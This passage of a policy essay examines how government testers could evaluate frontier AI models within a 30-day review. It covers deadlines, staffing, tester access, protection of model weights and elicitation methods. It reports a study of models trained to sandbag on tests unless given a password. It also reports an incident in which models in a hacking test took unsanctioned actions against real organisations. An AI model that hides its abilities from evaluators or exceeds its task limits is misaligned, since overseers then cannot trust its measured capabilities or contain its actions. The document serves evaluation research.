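4. If CAISI misses a deadline set by statute "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may release without penalty.
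5. Later versions need a new evaluation only if they pass set thresholds.

Developers could still give a model to private evaluators and testing partners before or during CAISI's review. OpenAI did not propose a number of days.

The rest of the blueprint is meant to make this workable. CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own budget, quicker hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers, and its director would report to a Cabinet-level official. Because tests tied to release don't cover what happens inside companies, organisations certified by CAISI would also assess the leading developers periodically. These assessments would start with the developers' internal use of powerful models and signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Developers would hire auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect their unreleased weights. Federal law would replace state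 laws on the same risks.

The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation. OpenAI doesn't discuss how this rule would interact with the deadline, but agencies presumably couldn't use a model released because CAISI ran out of time. Developers that want government business would then have a reason to let CAISI finish the evaluation.

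Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote a clause-by-clause commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) objects that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to meet its deadlines. If CAISI is too busy to finish a review in time, the model is released anyway. She finds this most worrying for catastrophic risks, since neither a published warning nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

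OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this, because the duty would start only once CAISI was ready. But CAISI may be able to handle this year's models and not next year's, and the blueprint has no rule for suspending the deadline if CAISI's budget is cut. The phrase "other constraints" is also broad enough to cover a delay that the developer caused, so a developer that was slow to provide access could let the deadline pass and then release the model without penalty. The pause rules above would prevent that.

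Khan accepts that there is value in not letting one government office block a company from selling its product, and her extension keeps most of that value. The best default probably depends on how the model scored on the screening tests. A model that scored low could be released when the review period ends. A model that crossed a danger threshold would get one automatic 15-day extension if its tests were unfinished. It could then be released too, unless an official with the legal power to stop it did so publicly. If either model is released before its review is complete, the developer should have to disclose this, and the testers should finish the work after release.

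### How many reviews run at once

Whether testers will often run out of time depends on how many reviews are under way at once. On average, this equals the number of models that arrive per day multiplied by the number of days each review lasts.

Reviewers could plausibly receive 30 models a year. Drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Ten developers with three important models each would account for the 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six releases in three months, a pace of 24 a year.

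With 30-day reviews, 30 models a year means 30 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 2.5 reviews at once. With 90-day reviews, it means 7.4. An institute needs more teams than the average, though, because models don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and each review occupies one team from start to finish, the numbers are:

| Length of review | Average number under way | Teams needed to be overloaded less than 5% of the time |
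|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 1.2 | 3 |
| **30 days** | 2.5 | 5 |
| **90 days** | 7.4 | 12 |

Real releases probably cluster more than this, since developers like to answer a competitor's launch with their own, so five teams is a low estimate for 30-day reviews. Extending half of the reviews by 15 days would also raise the average number under way from 2.5 to 3.1.

The same calculation illustrates Khan's objection. Two teams working without a break could complete about 24 30-day reviews a year. Under OpenAI's default, at least six of the 30 models would be released without a finished evaluation, most of them during the busiest weeks, when several companies were racing each other.

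Khan estimates that an earlier draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. If CAISI spent all of it on testing 30 models, it would have about $3.3 million for each. Khan considers the computing power for tests fairly cheap, and expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts, whom AI companies pay very well, and setting up classified computers.

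A longer review does not by itself mean more testing. An institute with 60 testers who each work 220 days a year would have 13,200 working days. If it tested 30 models a year, it could spend 440 of those days on each, whether a review lasted 30 days or 90. Tripling the period without hiring anyone would mean each tester worked on three times as many models at once. The extra weeks help only with work that more people can't speed up, such as a laboratory experiment with human volunteers or getting a software company to confirm a flaw.

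An institute short of staff would therefore do better to review fewer models than to extend each review. Raising the screening threshold for a full review, so that 15 models a year qualify instead of 30, doubles the staff days available for each model without delaying any release. It also makes the screen more likely to miss a dangerous model.

### A calendar for one 30-day review

The calendar below is for a review that starts on a Monday. It assumes that the developer gives two weeks' notice.

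| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| **14 days before** | The developer announces the submission date. Testers assign a team and practise on an early snapshot. |
| **3 working days before** | The developer submits everything on the list. Testers log in and check each item. |
| **1 (Monday)** | Testers accept the submission in writing. The developer freezes the weights, and the clock starts. |
| **2 to 5** | Testers run the short screens and decide where to concentrate. |
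| **8 to 19** | Specialists carry out the main tests. They report anything urgent on the day they confirm it. |
| **12** | Both sides list what is still missing. |
| **19 (Friday)** | Testers send their draft findings to the developer. |
| **22 to 24** | The developer corrects errors of fact and improves its safeguards. Testers check the changes as they come in. |
| **24** | Last day to request an extension. |
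| **25 and 26** | Testers finish the report. |
| **29** | Officials and the developer discuss the findings and the list of partners. |
| **30 (Tuesday)** | The review ends. Partners may get the model the next day. |

Of the 22 working days in this period, 14 go to the screens and the main tests, and the other eight go to starting up, replying, rechecking and reporting. Those 14 days are fewer than the 20 working days in the EU Code, so the testers have to do much of the designing and debugging during the two weeks of notice. Without any notice, 30 days would be too short for a thorough review.

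A 14-day review has ten working days. If overhead still took eight of them, two would be left for testing. Testers might get a week if they cut the overhead by giving the developer a single day to reply. That could be enough for a new version of a model they already knew well, but hardly enough for the first model of its kind. A 90-day review would leave nearly 60 working days for tests, more than most teams could use well unless the review included slow laboratory work.

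The developer's reply is useful because the developer knows the system best and may spot at once that a low score came from a broken tool. The reply is the most tempting part to cut, and dropping it would save three days, but the testers would then find such mistakes only after the report was out.

### What drug deadlines did to decisions

Testers who know when their time ends may work differently as the deadline approaches. The best evidence on this comes from drug review. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the agency aims to act on most applications by fixed dates.

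In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals piled up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Their manufacturers were also more likely to discontinue at least one form of the drug.

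These figures are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. For withdrawals, the data were compatible with odds from 1.3 to nearly 28 times as high. The study also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Difficult cases may both take until the deadline to review and be riskier, in which case hurrying did not cause the added risk.

FDA officials replied in the journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* in the American Journal of Political Science. They again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and some signs that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

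*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, examines informal deadlines in several countries. Approvals rose in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved at those times were associated with more harmful side effects. A drug does not become harder to assess because a holiday is coming, so this is better evidence that haste itself does damage. Together, the studies make it likely that deadlines lower the quality of some decisions, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

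A regime for AI can allow for this with little effort. Testers should finish their main work well before the last day, as in the calendar above, and officials should avoid scheduling several reviews to end at the same time, or any review to end just before a holiday. Officials should also record the day testers reached each conclusion, so that after a few years they can check whether late conclusions turned out wrong more often.

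The comparison with medicines has limits. An FDA reviewer who runs short of time still has to decide whether to approve a drug, so the harm from rushing is a bad approval. Under OpenAI's plan, testers don't approve anything, so the harm would be a thinner report, which is harder to notice. FDA reviewers also read evidence that others spent years collecting, whereas AI testers have to produce much of their own during the review. If they lose a week, they lose results as well as time to think, which probably makes a tight deadline worse for AI than for drugs.

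On the other hand, a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, faster than a drug company can recall pills from pharmacies. That makes a mistake easier to correct, unless the developer has published the weights.

Merger review is a poor guide to what should happen when time runs out on a model's review. Letting a release go ahead because officials haven't objected by the deadline is much riskier when the model could help someone shut down a hospital's network within a week. The same rule is tolerable for mergers because a bad merger raises prices gradually, and a court can still break up the company years later.

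## Giving testers access while keeping the weights secure

Thirty days of testing are of little use if testers can only prompt a finished product. But giving them more access to the model also increases what they could leak, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. Developers and testers therefore have to agree on how much access testers get, where the testing happens, and how each side protects the other's confidential information.

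### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box access to some of its inner workings and white-box access to all of them. The table divides these levels into the forms of access that testers usually ask for, and also includes giving testers a copy of the weights.

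| What testers get | What they can find out | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary queries** | What the public product does, and whether its safeguards hold | The test questions, which pass through the developer's servers |
| **A version without safeguards** | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Dangerous help, if a tester misuses the account |
| **Visible reasoning** | Whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it, refused, or held back | Text that a competitor could use to train an imitation |
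| **Permission to fine-tune** | What a thief or customer could bring out with further training | The testers' examples, and working recipes for removing safeguards |
| **Inspection of internals** | How likely rare answers are, and whether the model's internal activity shows signs of deception | Details of the model's design, and possibly some of the weights |
| **A copy of the weights** | All of the above, out of the developer's sight | The whole model |

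Developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI for government testing, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators need at least visible reasoning, a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to switch filters off, and 20 working days of access. They would add fine-tuning for models with a significant jump in ability, and consider this clearly feasible for developers today. Full inspection of a model's internals is more experimental. In January 2026 they found no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, though METR staff working inside Anthropic may have done so since.

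Access to internals helps most with rare behaviour. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose it gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who can see the probabilities need to ask the question only once, while testers who see only the answers would have to ask it about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. Seeing the probabilities helps less with long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many different ways.

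Testers also need documents, such as the developer's own test results and a description of the training data. Sometimes a small disclosure is enough. OpenAI once confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, without showing METR those results.

### What shallow access missed

An experiment by UK AISI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI shows how much difference permission to fine-tune can make. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

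In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and examine their internal activity for signs of deception, but could not train them. It correctly classified one of the five models, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. The team still classified only two models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

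Those false accusations matter if testers want to know whether a model is deceiving them, but they matter much less in a review of dangerous capabilities. A thief could also train the model, so the relevant score is the one after training, whatever the reason for the lower score before it.

The experiment also suggests that testers who must negotiate for access should ask to fine-tune a model before asking to inspect its internals. The internal signals were more useful than transcripts, but the honest models' odd habits set off false alarms.

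The result comes from one mid-sized open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with deliberately planted weaknesses. A model that underperformed without anyone planting a weakness might be harder to correct. Training on other kinds of task also failed to bring out the hidden abilities, so testers need worked examples of the same kind as the test. If the test is secret, the examples will be secret too, which limits where the training can happen.

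### Why most tests need no copy of the weights

Testers can have deep access to a model without holding a copy of its weights. They can upload training examples, and the developer can run the training on its own machines and give them a private connection to the result. The developer can also return token probabilities and internal activity through a private connection. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use even white-box methods this way while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on site at the developer's offices. The developer has to build the tools, and testers can't improvise as freely as they could with their own copy, but they can still run all the common tests.

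Every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to attack. A testing body that held a copy of each developer's latest model would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights so that it could keep its test questions private. They say the people who work directly with the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, often as employees.

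There are a few exceptions:

- **Classified tests.** If the questions contain secret attack methods, the government can't send them to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to come to the questions.
- **Equipment that can't be connected.** A replica of a military network or a power station's control system may have to stay offline.
- **Distrust of the developer.** Testers who suspect that a company is showing them a different model from the one it will release may want to run the model themselves.
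- **Weights that are about to be published.** Everyone will soon have a copy, so a theft would only bring the date forward, and testers should try whatever a downloader could.

### Testing on the developer's servers

The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the government or evaluator wants the same for its questions. Running the tests on the developer's servers protects the weights from the testers, but the developer can read the questions. Testers have to rely on a contract, in which the developer usually promises not to record the questions.

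Recorded questions could still end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined.

Testers can limit the damage by treating every question they have sent as no longer secret. They can also hold some questions back for comparison. If a later model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard ones that no model has seen, the old ones have probably leaked.

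Testers also may not know which model is answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists obstacles to testing through a developer's interface, including very low request limits, updates in the middle of a test, and weaker models that providers swap in without notice when their servers are busy. For a formal review, the developer should set aside servers that run only the frozen version, though testers would still have to trust the developer about what those servers are running.

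### Testing in a classified facility

If testing takes place in a classified facility instead, the government keeps its questions inside the building, but the developer has to send its model there and may not learn what happened to it.

NIST says CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the weights get there or who holds them. The developer could send employees with security clearance to run the model. They could then assure their colleagues that testers had handled the weights properly and that the tests had worked, without revealing the questions.

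The developer and the government have to delete a model fine-tuned on classified examples, because it contains secrets from both. The developer can't keep it because someone might extract the examples, and the government shouldn't keep it because it is still the developer's model with some changes.

### Testing on hardware that encrypts data in use

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Some newer chips keep the contents of memory encrypted even then, in a protected area called a secure enclave. Trask and colleagues used one to hide a model from its testers and the tests from the model's developer. The procedure goes roughly like this:

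1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. One side starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on. The chip encrypts the memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, a step called attestation. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects.
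4. The developer sends in the weights, and the testers send in their questions. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved.
5. The agreed results come out, and the enclave shuts down.

The fourth step is the hardest because the code can also be a trade secret. Each side may therefore black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, and none that could send data out.

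A small 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic used five test questions and GPT-2, an old and tiny model. In 2026 the method worked on a commercial model for the first time. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever seen, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private set of questions.

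The pilot protected Google's weights better than it protected AVERI's questions, because AVERI relied partly on Google to keep the questions hidden from Google itself. Google owned the model and the data centre, and its services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted these terms.

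Better software would remove only some of that reliance. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, explains that users must trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025. In both, the attacker places a small device between the memory and its slot. The attacks work because the chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time. Fixing this requires changing the chips. A guarded data centre keeps outsiders from trying these attacks, but its owner could still carry them out.

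The machine should therefore be in a building that belongs to neither side, if possible. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres for classified American government work, and these might be suitable, though Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to protecting weights with confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it reduced speed by about 1 to 3% when running models on well-configured machines, and by 10 to 13% when training on eight chips. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business and didn't test whether the protection holds, but they compared the same machine with encryption on and off.

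Model size may be more of a problem. Eight of the chips they tested together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with about a trillion weights at one byte each, plus working space. Larger models would need several machines joined by encrypted links, which the pilot didn't attempt. The pilot also used only questions and answers. In a long hacking exercise, the model has to operate tools on a simulated network, and the testers would have to put that network inside the enclave or connect it through a narrow, supervised channel.

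Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than the computing did. For a 30-day review, both would have to be finished before the 30 days begin.

### RAND's security levels and where things stand now

The usual scale for the protection of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in the report. The authors estimated which kinds of attacker could use each route, and defined five levels of security:

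| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **SL4** | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| **SL5** | Those states' top-priority operations |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Developers have since spent heavily on security but don't publish the security levels they meet, as the speaker noted in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website.

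The indirect evidence suggests that they are still short of SL5. Anthropic conceded in June that a determined state might well gain access to Mythos 5's dangerous abilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and finds that current AI chips still lack some of the protection needed. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a separate processor.

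Government testers don't publish a security level either. A classified facility has some advantages because the draft takes its rules on walls, shielding and entry from the American standard for such rooms. But that standard protects documents and conversations, and Thiergart and colleagues think it may need updating for AI data centres. A physically secure room can also still contain a badly configured server. The June order describes the protections for a covered model only in general terms, and any details are in the unpublished framework.

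An attacker can steal a model's weights from whichever site protects its copy least, so an outside inspector should confirm before the first delivery that the testers' site is at least as secure as the developer's.

### Rules for handling a copy

When testers need a copy of the weights, they and the developer should agree on eight points in writing. Several of the rules below adapt Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which is meant for developers, to cover two organisations.

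Testers need only one copy of the weights, on one machine in one building. They don't need a backup, because the developer can send the weights again. Every fine-tuned version counts as another copy and goes on the same register.

The weights should arrive encrypted, and the key should stay in hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. The developer and the testers should each hold part of the key, so that neither can unlock the weights alone. The developer can then end access by withholding its part. The contract should list when it may do so, so that it can't stop a test just because the test is going badly for it.

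Thiergart and colleagues would require **two authorised people to approve** any sensitive operation on the weights. In a review, one should come from each organisation, since two people with the same employer are more likely to cover for each other. The rule should apply to loading, copying, moving and deleting the weights, but not to each test, because that would make the work very slow.

**Vetting of staff.** The draft has five tiers of vetting, with new checks every 13 months for the top tier and every 18 months for the lowest. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort. Private evaluators often can't get the official clearances available to government testers, and the draft says private background checks may not be good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

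Vetting testers helps protect know-how as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the know-how behind AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Testers who move to a competitor take that knowledge with them, so those with deep access should accept a waiting period before joining another developer.

An access log should record who used the model, when, and how much data left the machine. The developer and the testers should each have a copy that the other can't alter. The content of the tests should go in a separate log that only the testers can read, so that the developer doesn't learn the questions from it.

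The amount of data that leaves is worth limiting as well as recording. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a cap built into the hardware, which works because weights are much larger than test results. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a thief would accept a rough version a quarter of that size. With a cap of 20 kilobytes a second, only 52 gigabytes could leave in 30 days, about a fifth of what the thief needs. The full text of a test that used 100 million tokens, about 400 megabytes, could still leave in under six hours.

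**Limits on use.** The agreement should allow only testing. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all the models and was "going to take advantage of that", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He may have meant only the testing programme, but the NSA breaks into foreign networks and could also use a model that is good at hacking in those operations. That use should require a separate contract. Other agencies should need the developer's consent to join the testing, and the developer should promise in turn never to train on the test questions.

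**Notice of a breach.** Testers must tell the developer about a possible loss of weights, and the developer must tell the testers about a possible leak of their questions. Each should do so within 24 hours of first suspecting a breach. The testers should also warn any other developer whose model is in the same building. Quick notice gives defenders time to prepare for a model whose safeguards a thief can remove, although it can't bring the weights back.

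**Proof of deletion.** Nobody can prove directly that no copy of the weights exists, but destroying the keys gives more assurance than a signed certificate, which doesn't verify the deletion. If the weights were readable only inside the enclave, any copy on a disk becomes useless once both parts of the key are destroyed. The attestation shows that the approved software had no way to export the weights, and the data log shows that too little data left the machine to contain them. Together these make a secret copy very unlikely unless the host physically attacked the memory, which is a reason to seal the cabinet and have both sides inspect it at the end.

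### A worked case: 30 days, a cyber review and fine-tuning

Suppose a developer submits a closed model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights that seems unusually good at hacking. The testers want to fine-tune it, because someone who stole the weights would do the same. Part of their benchmark is classified.

Running all the tests on the developer's servers would be quickest, but the classified tasks can't be run there. Running them all in a classified facility would exclude testers without clearance and keep the weights off the developer's servers for the whole month. An enclave in a commercial data centre would in principle protect both sides' secrets, but nobody has shown that it works for long hacking exercises, and the building might not be approved for classified material.

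The best choice is to split the work. Most of it stays on the developer's servers, while one encrypted machine in a government facility handles only the classified tasks. On the calendar for a 30-day review, it looks like this:

| Day | On the developer's servers | In the government facility |
|---|---|---|
| **Before day 1** | Testers practise on an early snapshot. | Both sides install the machine, approve the code and rehearse with an open-weight model. |
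| **1** | The developer freezes the weights, and both sides record their fingerprint. | |
| **2 to 5** | Testers run the short screens. | On day 5 the developer delivers one encrypted copy, and both sides check its fingerprint. |
| **8 to 12** | Testers fine-tune the model on unclassified examples. | Testers run the classified tasks on the unchanged model. |
| **15 to 19** | Testers repeat the unclassified tests on the fine-tuned version. | Testers fine-tune on classified examples and repeat the classified tasks. |
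| **22 to 26** | Testers check any changes to the safeguards. | The copy stays locked unless someone disputes a result. |
| **29** | The developer deletes the fine-tuned version and archives the original. | Both sides destroy their keys and inspect the machine. |

Even at the upper end of Asad and Grunseid's range, encryption would add only about six hours to a 48-hour training run. The work also takes little staff time. Taylor's team spent 80 person-hours on the training phase for five models, though it had prepared most of its methods beforehand.

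The fine-tuning should start with one worked example and go up to 16, the most that Taylor's team could use. The examples must be of the same kind as the test tasks but not the tasks themselves, or the model could memorise the answers. If the unchanged model solves 45 of 100 tasks and the trained one solves 62, the testers should report both figures and treat 62 as the estimate of what a thief would get. They shouldn't conclude from this evidence that the model was hiding its ability, since training can also improve models that weren't.

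The government physically hosts the copy in this set-up, so the developer bears more of the remaining risk. The developer's protections are its part of the key, the cap on outgoing data, and a cleared employee who is present whenever anyone opens the cabinet. The copy is also away for only 24 days, and it is locked for most of the last ten.

Nobody can rerun the classified version after day 29, which could matter if the developer later challenges the score. The testers should keep their examples and training settings, and the developer should keep the frozen original for at least a year, so that the two sides can rebuild the trained model if needed.

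If none of the tests are classified, the whole review can run on the developer's servers, without the government machine. In biology, where the most sensitive material is often the model's answers, testers may still want an enclave to keep their questions private, but they would rarely need their own copy of the model.

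## Running the tests within the review period

A 30-day review leaves testers about 14 working days for screening and testing, which is too short to work out the questions along the way. Most of the thinking has to come first. A workable order is:

1. Write down the questions, the scoring rules and the pass marks.
2. Check that every task and tool works.
3. Screen the model quickly in each area of danger.
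4. Elicit its full ability in the areas where the screen raises concern.
5. Attack the safeguards of the version that the developer plans to release.
6. Let the developer check the draft findings for errors of fact.

### Fixing the rules before the first run

Testers who choose their scoring rules after seeing the results can end up with the answer they expected, even if they are honest. The developer will also contest any late rule that goes against it, and the argument could use up days that the tests need. Testers should settle at least the points below before the review starts. The numbers are illustrative.

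| Point to settle | Example for a hacking test |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Can the model take over a small company's network without expert help? |
| **Version** | The final weights, with filters off |
| **Tasks** | 100 private exercises and one long simulated attack |
| **Tools** | A command line, Python, and a way to summarise earlier work |
| **Token limit** | 50 million per attempt at an exercise, 100 million for the simulated attack |
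| **Attempts** | Five per exercise, ten for the simulated attack |
| **Cheating** | Counts as failure, and a person checks every suspicious success |
| **Pass mark** | An average of 50% on the exercises, or one complete attack |

The testers can leave a dated copy of the plan with an outside official, so that both sides can later check that nobody changed it. The developer may see all of the plan except the tasks. Testers will still come across things they hadn't planned for, which they should follow up but report separately from the planned results.

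Institutes that use the same rules can build on each other's results, which helps when several governments test one model. In July 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That month UK AISI and CAISI also published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3. According to UK AISI's summary, they found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

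### Checking the tests before judging the model

A low score can mean a weak model or a broken test. To rule out a broken test, testers can rehearse on an older model whose score they already know, and have a person or a script solve each task in the intended way. A single unexpected failure is weak evidence of a broken test, though, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, according to UK AISI.

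In a joint exercise on two open models, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran baseline tests to confirm that their set-ups matched (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Each used the same limit of 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts per task. Without baseline tests, nobody can tell whether two institutes' results differ because they disagree about the model or because they installed the software differently.

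Broken tasks can also be dangerous. In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. It attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable to the model unless it went beyond its limits. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some runs went wrong even with sound instructions. UK AISI now checks that the intended solution works.

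### Screening without missing the long tasks

The screen takes up most of the first week and has to cover every area of danger. A better screen includes a few long tasks at the full token limit, even if this means running fewer short ones. Running many short tasks with a low limit would miss the abilities that matter most, because a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

Testers can save time by repeating some tasks more than others. If a model has solved a task in all of its first five attempts, a sixth adds almost no information, but a task with two successes in five is worth repeating. UK AISI has published a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Testers should set the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they may stop when the score is the one they want.

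### How tokens, attempts and tools change a score

If the screen raises concern, testers begin elicitation. Their effort can change a score as much as a new generation of models does. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

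| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| **TerminalBench** (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
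| **HealthBench** (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figures are rough because that test had only 12 problems. But the table shows that no single adjustment gets the best performance from a model on every task. Extra tokens barely improved medical advice, while a second or third answer helped a good deal.

Whether it is fair to let a model answer repeatedly depends on the threat. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. This suits hacking, where an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but it overstates a model's ability when the user has to act on one answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the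 model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

Models can complete much longer hacking tasks when the token limit is higher. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. No model finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

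Cost is a poor reason to set a low token limit. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 exercises would cost about $5,000. Newer models may cost more per token, but even ten times that total would be small compared with the testers' salaries. Long runs take days, and that time is a tighter constraint than the money.

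In the same study, UK AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token limit. UK AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at a little over 5 percentage points each, so one more doubling, to 100 million tokens, would take the model to about 35%. If the pass mark were 33%, whether the model passed would depend on which of the last two limits the testers used.

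So testers should keep doubling the limit until a doubling adds less than, say, 2 points, and report the score at each limit. If they run out of time while the score is still rising, they should report the last score as a minimum. This will happen often. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, their test for improvement was sensitive. With five attempts at each exercise, two late successes would have been enough to count a model as "still improving".

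Extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success, but they don't make the model any better. In April, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance, an attacker who makes five has a 1 − 0.7⁵ chance of at least one success, or about 83%. Testers should report both numbers. The 83% figure is relevant for an attacker who can practise in private or choose among many victims, while 30% is closer to the danger for a single well-watched network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

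Splitting a fixed number of tokens among several short attempts helps least on tasks that a model must work through step by step on a computer. Every model would have looked incapable of finishing "The Last Ones" if it had been given three attempts of 10 million tokens each.

The effect of tools is harder to measure. A model can't carry out a long attack without a command line, and a model that can't summarise its earlier work will eventually lose track of it. In the joint exercise, the institutes reran tasks without Python and without a command line to see how the results changed. UK AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement in its own study came from the model rather than the software around it. Testers should use the best software available and describe it in the report.

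### Attacking the safeguards

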